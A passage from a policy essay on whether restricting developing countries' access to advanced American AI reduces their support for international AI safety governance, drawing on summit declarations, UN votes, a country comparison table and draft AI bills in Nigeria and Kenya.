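The founders have received little in return so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about eight a year for each member of the Group of 77. According to Xinhua, the founding agreement commits the organisation to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but no report of the agreement mentions a limit on what Chinese developers may build. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but the organisation has only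 29 members.

### Whether exclusion has lowered support

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* makes the claim most plainly, arguing that the thinking behind export controls and "technological blockades" makes countries less willing to take part in AI safety governance. The report cites research for its separate point that such controls fail to stop AI from spreading, but none for its claim about willingness. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, Chinese companies with an interest in looser controls, though one of its two leaders was a Cambridge researcher.

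If exclusion reliably lowered support, excluded governments should be the reluctant ones. The best-documented cases do not fit that pattern.

| Government | Access to restricted American technology in 2026 | Position on international AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Not on the reported Glasswing list; chip licences required from November | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration, wants UN-based governance, co-founded WAICO |
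| Kenya | Not on the reported Glasswing list | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration, belongs to the network of AI safety bodies |
| India | On the reported Glasswing list | Hosted the New Delhi summit with a voluntary text, stayed out of WAICO |
| Paraguay | Not on the reported Glasswing list | Voted against the UN panel's members, endorsed the New Delhi declaration |
| United States | Full | Voted against the UN panel's members, endorsed the New Delhi declaration |

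Brazil and Kenya were left out but still supported AI governance, and both took part in the G7's discussions at France's invitation. The United States has the best access of any country and is the strongest opponent of a UN role. Exclusion therefore doesn't always turn a government against AI governance, and a government can have other reasons to oppose it. Exclusion may still have an effect, because Brazil might have offered more if its banks had been able to use Mythos.

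No developing country is known to have refused a safety commitment because of the June directive, or to have made access to a particular model a condition for signing one. The closest response came from the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to the Group of 77 but is rich. Its assistant foreign minister asked for strategic partners to be part of the process, in effect offering to cooperate on safety in return for a say.

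Development priorities explain developing countries' lukewarm interest in catastrophic risk better than exclusion does. The African Union wrote its strategy two years before the directive, and the Group of 77 made much the same requests in April as in July. If these priorities are the main reason, selling these countries access to Mythos would do little to increase their interest, though paying for inspectors, computing time and university departments might do more.

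Distrust of the safety agenda is harder to separate from exclusion, because exclusion can cause it. Okolo and Raji describe how principles from the EU and the OECD gained influence without most developing countries taking part. The Group of 77 insists on "policy space", the freedom to choose one's own rules, which suggests that its members fear being left out again. But this grievance is about who writes the rules, and it predates any restriction on Mythos.

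Alignment with a great power only partly explains countries' positions on AI governance. It may explain Belarus's decision to join WAICO, but hardly Brazil's or Indonesia's. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea are aligned with the United States, yet all four joined the EU's statement welcoming the UN panel that the United States opposed.

While the United States, the leading AI power, rejects the UN's authority over AI, diplomats have little reason to draft a binding UN treaty on frontier models. Developing countries therefore have no such treaty to vote for, which makes it harder to tell whether they would support one. Their enthusiasm for the UN may also be partly a reaction to American resistance.

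### Support for talks and support for binding limits

Governments could attend talks, endorse voluntary principles, report their large data centres, admit foreign inspectors, or give up a profitable project because a treaty forbids it, with each step demanding more than the last. The record of summits and UN votes covers only the first two steps. It shows that developing countries want AI governance to exist and want to take part in it, but hardly anyone has publicly asked them whether they would admit inspectors.

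Exclusion might make governments less willing to accept demanding commitments, such as inspections, without making them less willing to attend talks. Suppose that 90 of 100 governments would attend talks and 40 would accept inspectors, and that a directive like June's cut the number accepting inspectors to 20 without changing attendance. The same 90 delegations would attend the talks in New York next May, and an observer counting them would conclude that the directive had done no harm.

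Bills in Nigeria and Kenya offer a little evidence that developing countries do not object to binding rules as such. Okolo and Raji report that four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One of them would require risk assessments and impose penalties. A Kenyan bill would require licences for AI and robotics, although critics say it lacks effective enforcement. Neither country had enacted its legislation when Okolo and Raji wrote. A parliament can also change its own laws later, a power it would partly give up under a treaty.

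A coalition of the countries that control the chip supply could also impose limits without waiting for other countries' support, as MIRI's team proposes. Developing countries might well sign if they would otherwise lose access to chips. Buchanan and Keohane's remark about small democracies and the World Trade Organization would apply to them too. A government that signs because refusing would do it too much harm has not really consented, and it has little reason to keep to the rules once the threat fades.
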